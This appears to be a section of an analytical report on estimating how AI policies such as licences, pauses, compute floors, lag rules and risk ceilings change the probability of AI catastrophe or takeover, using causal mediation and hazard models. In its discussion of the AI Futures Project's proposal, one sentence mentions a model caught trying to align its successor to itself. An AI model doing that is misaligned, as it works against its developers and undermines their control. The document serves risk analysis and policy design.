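The simplest case has one channel with two values. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent if safety investment is low and 10 percent if it is high, and that a licence raises the chance of high investment from 30 to 70 percent. Without the licence, the risk is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 percent. With it, the risk is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 percent, so the licence lowers the risk by four percentage points.

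Both sums use the same two figures for the risk at each level of investment. This is valid only if the policy affects risk solely through the listed channels. In that case, someone who knew the value of every channel would learn nothing more about the risk by learning whether the licence was in force.

Economists use the same rule to predict the effects of programmes whose results take years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine an experiment, which gives a programme's effect on short-term measures, with separate records that link those measures to the long-term outcome. In the linear case, they multiply the effect on each measure by that measure's regression coefficient and add the products. They tested this on a job-training programme in California by setting aside the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and predicting them using data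 from three others. A prediction from the first six quarters of data came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years.

Nobody has equivalent records for AI catastrophes, so P(catastrophe given m) has to come from judgement or from a model built on judgement. Athey and colleagues could also test their key assumption, because they had the Riverside results and had only set them aside. They point out that the assumption has no testable implications when no dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome, which is the case when estimating the effect of an AI policy on catastrophe.

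### Effects that bypass the channels

In a well-known case from medicine, researchers regarded ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, as an intermediate measure that could stand in for cardiac deaths. A drug that reduced these arrhythmias won approval, but later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, give several ways such a reversal can happen. One is that the treatment also affects the final outcome directly, in the opposite direction to its effect through the intermediate measure.

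For a licence, retaliation by a rival government would be a direct effect of this kind. To allow for it, the analyst lets the risk at given channel values depend on the policy as well:

P(catastrophe under the policy) = Σ_m P(catastrophe given m and the policy) × P(m under the policy).

The policy's total effect then splits into two parts. Write r₁(m) for the risk at channel values m with the policy in force and r₀(m) for the risk at the same values without it. Write p₁(m) and p₀(m) for the probabilities of those values with and without the policy. Then

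change in risk = Σ_m r₀(m) × [p₁(m) − p₀(m)] + Σ_m [r₁(m) − r₀(m)] × p₁(m).

The first sum is the effect through the channels, and the second is the direct-effect term. In the example above, the first sum is minus four points. Suppose retaliation would add three points of risk if safety investment were low and none if it were high. Under the licence, investment has a 30 percent chance of being low, so the direct-effect term is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points and the risk falls by 3.1 points overall. An expert who assumed today's 70 percent chance of low investment would put the direct-effect term at 2.1 points and understate the reduction in risk. The question about other effects therefore has to specify the channel values expected with the policy.

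Statisticians would call the channels mediators. The part of a policy's effect that passes through them is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the distinction with a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make clots more likely. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking it would otherwise be to become pregnant, while its direct effect is biological and should hold anywhere. Similarly, a licence's total effect in one country may be a poor guide to its effect in another where developers would respond differently.

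Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. Giving him the drug without aspirin does nothing. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the direct and indirect effects measured from the untreated state are both zero, yet the treatment cures him. Pearl proves that the two effects add up to the total in linear models, and that in general the analyst has to measure one from the untreated state and the other from the treated state, as the formula above does. An audit requirement could resemble the drug if audits are useless without in-house safety staff and developers hire such staff only because of the licence.

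A policy can also change how a channel affects risk. According to *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a paper on choosing whom to treat when results arrive late, the method fails if the intervention changes the relationship between the intermediate measures and the outcome. Under a licence, developers might spend more on safety but direct the money to whatever the regulator asks for on its forms. The same safety share would then provide less protection. The formula counts this as a direct effect, although most people would call it a problem with safety investment.

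Evidence on how often intermediate measures mislead comes mainly from online platforms, which run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for an effect to change sign between the short and the long run. In 95 percent of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. One exception comes from Facebook, which switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

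Most of these experiments test small changes to a mature product, and the participants said short-run measures may work poorly for radical changes. A first licensing law for frontier AI is closer to a radical change, so the platforms' good record is only modestly reassuring.

### Intervening and conditioning

Every term in the formula refers to what would happen if somebody imposed the policy, whereas conditional forecasts describe futures where the policy happens to pass. The two can differ enough to reverse the apparent effect of a law.

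Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI accident next year. Legislators have a 60 percent chance of passing a strict law if the accident happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Without the law, the later risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if the accident has happened and 10 percent if it hasn't. The law would cut each risk by a fifth, to 24 percent and 8 percent respectively.

| | With the law | Without the law | Apparent or actual effect |
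|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in futures where legislators choose for themselves | 17.6% | 12.0% | 5.6 points higher |
| Risk if someone imposes the choice on every future | 11.2% | 14.0% | 2.8 points lower |

The first row shows the law's effect in the wrong direction because 60 percent of the futures with the law have had the accident, compared with 10 percent of those without it. The second row keeps the chance of an accident at 20 percent with or without the law. In Pearl's notation, the 11.2 percent is P(catastrophe | do(law)), the probability of catastrophe if someone puts the law in place regardless of the events that would normally lead to it.

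Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back unless a specified decision goes ahead. Futarchy is a proposal to make decisions by comparing the prices in such markets. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. If a market on nuclear war were conditional on the American president ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine, its price would reflect the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. It would also reflect whatever the order revealed about the president's mood and what else he might do.

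Dynomight argues that the difficulty remains even if decision-makers must follow the market's prices. In Dynomight's example, one coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and another has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The coin whose contract trades at the higher price gets tossed. That contract pays a dollar for heads, and buyers of the other contract get a refund. A trader will pay more for the second coin's contract, although that coin is slightly less likely to land heads, because if it always lands tails, others will probably find out and bid the price down, and she will get her money back. One commenter replied that this incentive disappears when the trader's own bid might be what gets the coin tossed. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, had warned in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision-makers know things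 that traders don't. In his reply to Dynomight, he maintained that the most profitable estimate is also the one to use for decisions.

The premise of an unrelated political bargain reduces this problem in the channel estimates, but the same problem can arise in the risk model. An expert asked for the probability of catastrophe given high safety investment may give a high figure, reasoning that developers spend heavily only when they have seen something frightening. The formula should use the risk that would result if somebody raised safety investment and changed nothing else. For the same reason, the multipliers from McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees can't go straight into a risk model.

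Even abundant data can't always separate causes from correlations. Sigerson and colleagues note that people who use a platform a lot this week also tend to use it a lot next year, partly because they have more free time, so the correlation overstates how much changing this week's use would change next year's. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service with far more data than experts on AI risk have. There, several standard methods for estimating effects without an experiment often gave biased answers, some with the wrong sign.

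### Estimating channels jointly and adding hazards

The formula requires the probability of each combination of channel values, so separate estimates for each channel are not enough if the same circumstance affects several of them.

Suppose the regulator is equally likely to enforce the licence strictly or laxly. Strict enforcement would produce a dangerous period of 24 months with a hazard of 0.5 percent a month. Lax enforcement would produce a period of 12 months with a hazard of 1 percent a month. Either way, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 11.3 percent. Now suppose one expert estimates the length of the period and another estimates the monthly hazard. Each correctly reports two equally likely values, but the analyst treats the two estimates as independent. She therefore gives a quarter of the weight to a 24-month period at 1 percent a month and another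 quarter to a 12-month period at 0.5 percent, neither of which can happen. This raises her average probability of catastrophe to 12.4 percent. If the risk without the licence is also 11.3 percent, the licence appears to increase the risk when it actually leaves it unchanged.

The remedy is to ask first about the shared cause, here the strictness of enforcement, and then about each channel at each level of strictness. When one channel changes another, the analyst can estimate the number of developers first, then the safety share for each possible number. This gives the right total but doesn't show how much of it comes from each channel. Pearl notes that if the licence also changes the safety share by other routes, it may be impossible to estimate from data the effect along a single chain, such as from the licence to the number of developers to the safety share to risk. Claims that a certain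 percentage of a policy's benefit comes from reduced racing therefore need extra assumptions, even if the overall estimate is sound.

The total risk from several kinds of catastrophe can be calculated by adding their cumulative hazards and converting the sum to a probability. If the cumulative hazard is 0.20 for loss of control and 0.05 for misuse, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22.1 percent. Converting each hazard separately gives probabilities of 18.1 and 4.9 percent. Their sum, 23.0 percent, is too high because it counts twice the futures in which both catastrophes would have happened. The error is small when the hazards are small, but hazards of 1.2 and 0.9 would give probabilities of 70 and 59 percent, which add up to an impossible 129 percent.

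Hazards can be added because each is the rate at which one kind of catastrophe occurs when neither kind has occurred yet. If the first hazard is 2 percent per month in a given month and the second is 1 percent, the hazard of either catastrophe is 3 percent per month. The analyst should therefore add the hazards first and convert the total into a probability at the end. She must also evaluate both hazards in the same state of the world, because an event such as a theft of model weights could raise both.

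### A policy worked through in full

The following example uses all four channels, with invented numbers. Without the policy, the cumulative hazard over the whole dangerous period is 0.20 for loss of control and 0.05 for misuse, as above, so the probability of catastrophe is 22.1 percent. Experts expect the policy to multiply development time by 1.25, cut the number of frontier developers from four to three, multiply safety investment by 1.5 and multiply access to dangerous capabilities by 0.7. The safety figure already includes any change caused by the fourth developer leaving, and the policy has no direct effect.

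The risk model has four exponents. Loss-of-control hazard varies with development time to the power −0.5, with the number of developers to the power 0.3, and with safety investment to the power −0.4. So doubling the development time would cut this hazard by 29 percent, doubling the number of developers would raise it by 23 percent, and doubling safety investment would cut it by 24 percent. Misuse hazard is proportional to access, so its exponent is 1.

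| Channel | Change under the policy | Exponent | Factor on the hazard | Fall in risk if only this changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | × 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.8944 | 1.7 points |
| Developers | 4 to 3, or × 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.9173 | 1.3 points |
| Safety investment | × 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.8503 | 2.4 points |
| Dangerous access | × 0.7 | 1 | 0.7000 | 1.2 points |

The first three factors apply to loss of control, and the last applies to misuse:

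Loss of control: 0.20 × 0.8944 × 0.9173 × 0.8503 = 0.1395.

Misuse: 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035.

The total is 0.1745, and 1 − e^(−0.1745) is 16.0 percent. The policy therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.1 percentage points. The separate falls in the last column add up to 6.5 points before rounding, which is more than the combined fall because each assumes that the other channels haven't already removed some of the hazard.

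This calculation treats every channel estimate as exact, so the sum over m has one term for each scenario. If each channel had a range of possible values, the analyst would repeat the calculation for every combination of values and weight the results. This can change the average as well as produce an interval around it.

The four multipliers (1.25, 0.75, 1.5 and 0.7) describe the policy. Someone who knows the bill and the industry could estimate them without any opinion about whether AI is dangerous. The two baseline hazards, the four exponents and the rule that the factors multiply describe the world, so they stay the same when the analyst evaluates another policy.

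The second policy is the law discussed earlier that raises the safety share from 5 to 15 percent. It triples safety investment and, if the computing power comes from capability research, lengthens Gan's takeoff period from 18 to about 19.3 months. If development time grows in the same proportion, and the law doesn't change the number of developers or dangerous access, the loss-of-control hazard becomes 0.20 × 3^(−0.4) × (19.3/18)^(−0.5), or 0.1245. Adding the misuse hazard of 0.05 brings the probability of catastrophe to 16.0 percent. This matches the first policy's result only by coincidence, and the match depends on the world inputs. If the exponent on safety investment were −0.3, the risk would be 16.5 percent under the first policy and 17.2 percent under the spending law, because the spending law relies more on safety research.

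People who disagree about the baseline may still agree about the proportional effect. If a sceptic divides both starting hazards by ten, the risk falls from 2.5 to 1.7 percent, less than one percentage point, but the cumulative hazard still falls by 30 percent, as it does with the original hazards. If experts and superforecasters disagree mainly about the starting level, as METR's small pilot suggested, it would make sense to ask them for proportional effects.

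The exponent on development time is the most contestable world input, because experts could disagree even about its sign. In the earlier licence example, each extra month added a month of danger, which would correspond to an exponent of 1. The −0.5 used here means that extra time for safety work reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it. With an exponent of 1 and everything else unchanged, the policy would lower the risk only to 20.5 percent. Experts who agreed on every effect of the bill could therefore still reach risk estimates 4.5 points apart if they disagreed about this exponent.

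### Scores, networks and hazard models

The rule in the example is one of many an analyst might use. The simplest is a weighted score. The analyst rates the policy on each channel, say from −2 to 2, multiplies each rating by a weight for that channel's importance, and adds the products. Safety engineers similarly combine ratings of a failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection into a risk priority number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) places such methods between qualitative description and full quantification.

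A score can rank policies, and anyone can see why one ranked higher. Participants in the platform workshop valued this, and Sigerson and colleagues report that people lose trust in an elaborate index when nobody can explain why it moved. But a score isn't a probability, so a government can't use it to determine whether a policy removes half a percentage point of risk or ten. A policy also earns the same points for its effect on one channel regardless of what happens in the others. If strict security had already reduced misuse hazard from 0.05 to 0.001, halving access again would achieve almost nothing, but the policy would still earn full points for access.

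Taking logarithms turns the worked example's loss-of-control rule into a weighted sum, with weights of −0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, so a score of this kind could represent loss of control well. The score fails once misuse is included, because the combined hazard is the sum of the two hazards, not of their logarithms.

A Bayesian network can represent both the dependence between channels and the ways they combine. For example, the strictness of enforcement would be a variable with arrows to the length of the dangerous period and to the monthly hazard, so impossible combinations would receive no weight. If the arrows stand for causes, the network also distinguishes intervening from conditioning. To estimate a law's effect, the analyst deletes the arrow from "accident" to "law" and sets the law to "passed".

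The drawback is the number of judgements the network requires. If each of the four channels has three levels, the table for catastrophe needs 3⁴ = 81 probabilities, and allowing for a direct effect of the policy doubles that to 162. If one level is "three to five developers", the network can't represent a fall from four to three, and finer levels would make the table even larger. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, also point out that standard networks cannot contain loops. This makes racing hard to model, because one developer's haste makes a second hurry, which puts more pressure on the first. Analysts can avoid the loop by giving each month its own copy of every variable, but this requires more judgements.

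Most AI risk models avoid some of this work by treating their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. However, five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45, so an analyst who wants to estimate every correlation soon runs out of evidence. Touzet and colleagues mention another option, copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions into one with a chosen pattern of dependence. A copula can make long delays and low hazards occur together, but it doesn't specify which causes which, so on its own it isn't enough to predict what happens when a policy changes one of them.

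A dynamic hazard model tracks capability, safety knowledge and competition month by month, calculates a hazard for each month and adds up the results. It can represent the racing loop directly, because each developer's pace in one month can depend on its rivals' pace in the month before. It can also account for whether a delay comes early or late. The rule in the worked example includes hazards but not their timing, so a 25 percent longer development time has the same effect whether the delay comes before or after dangerous systems exist.

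Every link in a dynamic model needs an equation and at least one number, but there is little or no data for most links. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding time and feedback to a model greatly increases the number of inputs and the uncertainty of the output. One-off political events, such as a treaty or a war over chips, are also hard to model as smooth monthly rates. An analyst can add them by hand, but they fit more naturally into a network as yes-or-no variables.

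The workshop's participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models, partly because different decisions require different information. A regulator who must decide whether the risk is above a fixed limit needs a trustworthy estimate of its level, and may want that estimate to rest on cautious assumptions. A legislator choosing between a licence and a spending requirement mainly needs to know which would reduce risk more. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank interventions in the same order. The two policies in the worked example tie at 16.0 percent, so it would be worth building both a network and a monthly model to see whether both rank the same policy first.

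## Development speed and safety research

The worked example used a single exponent for development time, but the value of an extra month depends on how much safety researchers learn in it and on how dangerous the systems already in use are. Suppose those systems add a hazard of 0.01 a month, and the rest of development will add a cumulative hazard of 0.5. If a month of safety research removes 4 percent of that future hazard, waiting a month removes 0.02 and adds 0.01. If the research removes only 1 percent, waiting removes 0.005 and still adds 0.01, so the delay makes a catastrophe more likely.

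The 1 percent in this example is a state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. A deployed system can act against its developers' intentions on any day, so state hazard builds up month by month. Developers also face a step hazard, the danger of advancing to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so if nobody learns anything in the meantime, total step hazard stays the same and total state hazard rises.

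### The AI Futures Project's worked example

Much of the modelling of this trade-off starts from one paragraph in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In that paragraph's hypothetical example, independent assessors with full access to the leading companies judge that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

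The government then introduces a safety-case regime. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Under the regime, no company may exceed a set level of assessed risk. The assessors think this would reduce the probability of takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says that, with three frontier companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each. It offers all these numbers as illustrations, and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

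The figure of 1 percent a month depends on how long the takeoff period lasts, which the example doesn't specify for the regulated case. A 40 percent probability of takeover is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of the three companies. Over 18 months this is 0.95 percent a month, which rounds to 1. But 18 months is the length at full speed, and the regime is supposed to slow development. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the period could stretch to 30 months. Each company's hazard would then have to average 0.57 percent a month to keep the probability of takeover at 40 percent. If it averaged 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard would be 0.9 and the probability 59 percent.

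The group would set the legal monthly maximum higher than this average because it expects less risk early in the takeoff period than late.

### Gan's takeoff model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) turned the earlier laboratory example into a dynamic hazard model. At full speed, the laboratory gives half its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does.

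Capability, F, runs from 0 when AI first fully automates coding to 1 at the end of the takeoff period. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is total computing power and x is the share that goes to capability research. The factor φ(F) reflects the help that researchers get from their own AI models. It increases tenfold over the takeoff period. Computing power grows eightfold in 18 months, so by the end research is about 28 times as fast as at the start. The laboratory needs 15 months for the first half of the capability range and only three for the second.

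Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)],

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. The yield, σ, is the amount learned in a month at the usual 5 percent share. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can, for example, study models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, the share would be 20 times the usual one, but learning would be only 2.74 times as fast.

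Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, both before any protection. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves their sum. In the basic version, what researchers learn about early systems protects equally well against later ones.

Gan chose h and k so that, at full speed, each kind of hazard contributes half of the total, and three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range, which is the last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and a month at that final rate would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. These are assumptions about how the hazard is distributed, and many of the model's results about timing depend on them.

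### A twelve-month pause

To find a value for the yield, Gan treated the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share and computing power stops growing, so development afterwards follows the full-speed path exactly.

The fitted yield is 0.0861 a month, so each month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Over 12 months S rises by 1.03, which cuts later hazard to 36 percent of its former level, since e^(−1.03) is 0.36. The cumulative hazard after the pause therefore falls from 1.386 to 0.49, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 39 percent. The early system also carries a small hazard while the laboratory waits, which adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard over the year and brings the probability to 40 percent.

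This matches the AI Futures Project's figure because Gan chose the yield to produce it, so the match is not independent evidence that a year's pause would work this well. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. If the group had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same procedure would have produced a yield of about 3.6 percent a month.

The fitted yield may also include benefits that don't come from research. Under the AI Futures Project's regime, a company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself could withdraw that model. Companies would also have a reason to pay for better monitoring and to use safer but less efficient designs. Gan's calibration attributes the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent to a year of ordinary safety research. If some of the fall would come from these other measures, a month of research is worth less than 8.3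 percent.

The pause lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months, which cuts the cumulative hazard by 63 percent under the fitted yield. This corresponds to an exponent of about −2 on development time, compared with the invented −0.5 in the earlier example.

### Slowing the early months or the late ones

The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow development and recommends starting with the simplest. A temporary pause could be a rule requiring companies to use all their computing power for external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers. Companies would have none left for training, although they could still prepare data for later training runs.

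Compute floors would let some training resume. In the group's example, companies give at least 70 percent of their computing power to external inference and at least 25 percent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The group still assumes that some of the safety share would go to capability research, equivalent to another 5 percent of computing power.

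Cutting the research share from 50 to 10 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to about 28 months under Gan's equation for capability. Gan's own version of the floors leaves 7.7 percent for research, which lengthens the period to exactly 30 months. In that case, nearly all of the added time comes in the first half of the capability range, which takes 26 months instead of 15. The second half lengthens only from 2.9 to 3.8 months, because the laboratory has by then had almost another year of growth in computing power.

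The AI Futures Project's model has the same pattern, which the group considers a serious weakness of the floors. The group would much prefer to add time late in the takeoff period, when moving too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research.

A lag rule would let companies use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule has more effect later in the takeoff period, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one when AI is improving slowly. By Gan's equations, the rule would slow research by about 17 percent if it took effect at the start of the takeoff period and by about 60 percent if it took effect halfway through the capability range, because nine months before that halfway point the laboratory had covered only a tenth of the range. The AI Futures Project also likes the rule because it has little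 effect if takeoff is slow, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself.

The fourth option, the cap on assessed risk, adds time wherever the assessors see danger and rewards companies for reducing risk in other ways. The group considers it the best regime if governments implement it well, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a malicious government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

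### The value of a month

Gan's model gives a simple rule for when waiting helps. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the safety knowledge gained in a month of waiting, and w the monthly state hazard of the current system. If development then continues along the same path as before, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard by

value of a month = m × A − w.

At the start of the takeoff period, the value of pausing is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. It falls as development proceeds, because the current system becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and it turns negative at month 15.9. If the laboratory moves its capability computing power into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns at half the usual speed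 and the value turns negative at month 14.8. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, a pause with all computing power on inference, therefore stops being useful soonest.

A pause in the last days of the takeoff period would be disastrous, because the state hazard is then about 0.6 a month. A one-month pause would carry roughly a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, with almost no later hazard left to reduce. This result assumes that half the full-speed hazard is state hazard. If the share were a tenth, the value of a pause would stay positive until about month 17.

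Gan's result seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. The two are partly discussing different measures, since assessors could make a company withdraw a dangerous system, whereas a pause in Gan's model leaves such a system in use. Their assumptions also differ, as the AI Futures Project expects safety research to become more productive as AI improves, while the basic version of Gan's model keeps its yield constant. Gan tested this difference with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capabilities to safety. The table gives the best time to start the pause and the remaining probability of catastrophe, down from 75 percent.

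| Yield at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Even if safety research becomes more productive over time, that alone doesn't justify waiting to pause, because knowledge gained early reduces risk throughout later development. Waiting is clearly better only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then the gain is small, with a remaining risk of 27 percent instead of the 30 percent left by an immediate pause. Experts who disagree about when to pause could therefore benefit from estimating how much of today's safety research will still apply to far more capable systems.

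Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). According to Gan, Bostrom's multiphase model also shows that a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one, because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Like Bostrom's, Gan's condition for a useful month weighs safety gained against exposure, but it adds an explicit safety share and treats research productivity as unknown.

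The timing results also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because highly capable AI that remains under control can help align its successors. If danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained in the final months protects against all of the later danger, so a late delay can be worthwhile.

If safety research achieves nothing, the three kinds of rule have different effects. Gan's compute floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every capability level. This corresponds to an exponent of about +0.3 on development time. A lag rule strict enough to use up a year of delay would raise the probability by 16.8 points, because it adds time when systems are most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points if computing power kept growing during the pause, because the laboratory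 would then move through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces total state hazard.

This last result requires step hazard to increase only in proportion to speed. If rapid jumps are disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly after a pause could do more harm than the pause does good. People who worry about this call the computing power left unused during a pause an overhang. Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and the AI Futures Project warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

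Gan also compared the rules across ten versions of the safety technology, with different yields, rates of knowledge loss and danger after takeoff. Compute floors lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The lag rule's effect ranged from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. One modeller chose the assumptions behind these ranges, so they don't show how likely each outcome is. But they suggest that an expert can be more confident about the direction of the floors' effect than of the lag rule's.

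### Safety research without delay

A policy can also increase safety research without slowing development by diverting computing power from customer services. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan limited customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. With most of the extra safety research done early, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk was lower. Cumulative hazard fell by nearly half in both cases.

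Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well improved the result by less than one percentage point at this level of cost. Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power depends on how well the research chips can serve customers after the takeoff period ends. If they can serve customers well, finishing late hurts customers a lot, and they lose less by giving up some computing power now. If they are poorly suited to serving customers, delay does less harm, and it is better to take the computing power from capability research.

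Gan (2026) estimates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent if every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 percent, but could still choose how fast to develop. This is equivalent to an exponent of about −0.37 on safety investment, close to the −0.4 in the worked example. The −0.4 was invented and Gan's value depends on the fitted yield, so the agreement doesn't support either value.

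### Guaranteeing both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that development won't fall so far behind schedule that a rival overtakes it. Gan asks when a government can make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In the scenario, the ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows each capability level to arrive up to 12 months late.

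Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To divide the hazard by 57, which takes nearly six halvings, researchers must raise S to ln 57, or about 4.05. With all computing power on safety research, S grows by 0.0861 × 2.74, or 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so researchers have 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the fitted yield implies, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

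This minimum is optimistic because it assumes that safety research gets all the computing power for 30 months. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year. By the end of that year, its total computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed path one year late with only 12.5 percent of its computing power on capability research and the rest on safety. Nobody has shown whether a suitable policy exists when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value.

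At 69 percent, the policy leaves a catastrophe probability of 8 percent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, seven and a half months of learning first would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the regulator keep the same promise with a much smaller loss to customers.

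A lower estimate of the danger at full speed doesn't change these minimums, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. They depend more on the assumption that early knowledge continues to help. In the basic version, the workable policy needs 21 percent more productivity than the theoretical minimum. If half of early knowledge is lost as capability rises, it needs 2.2 times the minimum. The minimums are also fractions of a yield that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent. A guess of 60 percent would have produced a yield of 3.6 percent a month, which is 43 percent of Gan's value and too low for any policy to keep both promises.

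A ceiling on the monthly hazard also only weakly limits the total risk. A hazard that stayed at 4.92 percent for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than full speed in the original example. The policies in Gan's scenario do much better because their hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

A rule that fixes shares of computing power, such as the floors, produces the same dates however productive safety research is. Under a risk ceiling, the delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that causes a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity causes one of 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. An analyst would need a separate estimate of the ceiling's delay for each level of productivity, because productivity is an assumption about the world that now also determines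 the policy's effect on a channel.

### Direct judgements about time and risk

Some forecasters have linked the time available for safety work to risk without using a model. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans that require progressively less political will. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company with limited computing power and little support from its leaders. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

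A world with ten years of international cooperation would probably also have better security, less racing and more safety researchers, so the estimated 68-point difference between the plans includes the effects of these as well as of the extra time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has a Plan A of its own, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

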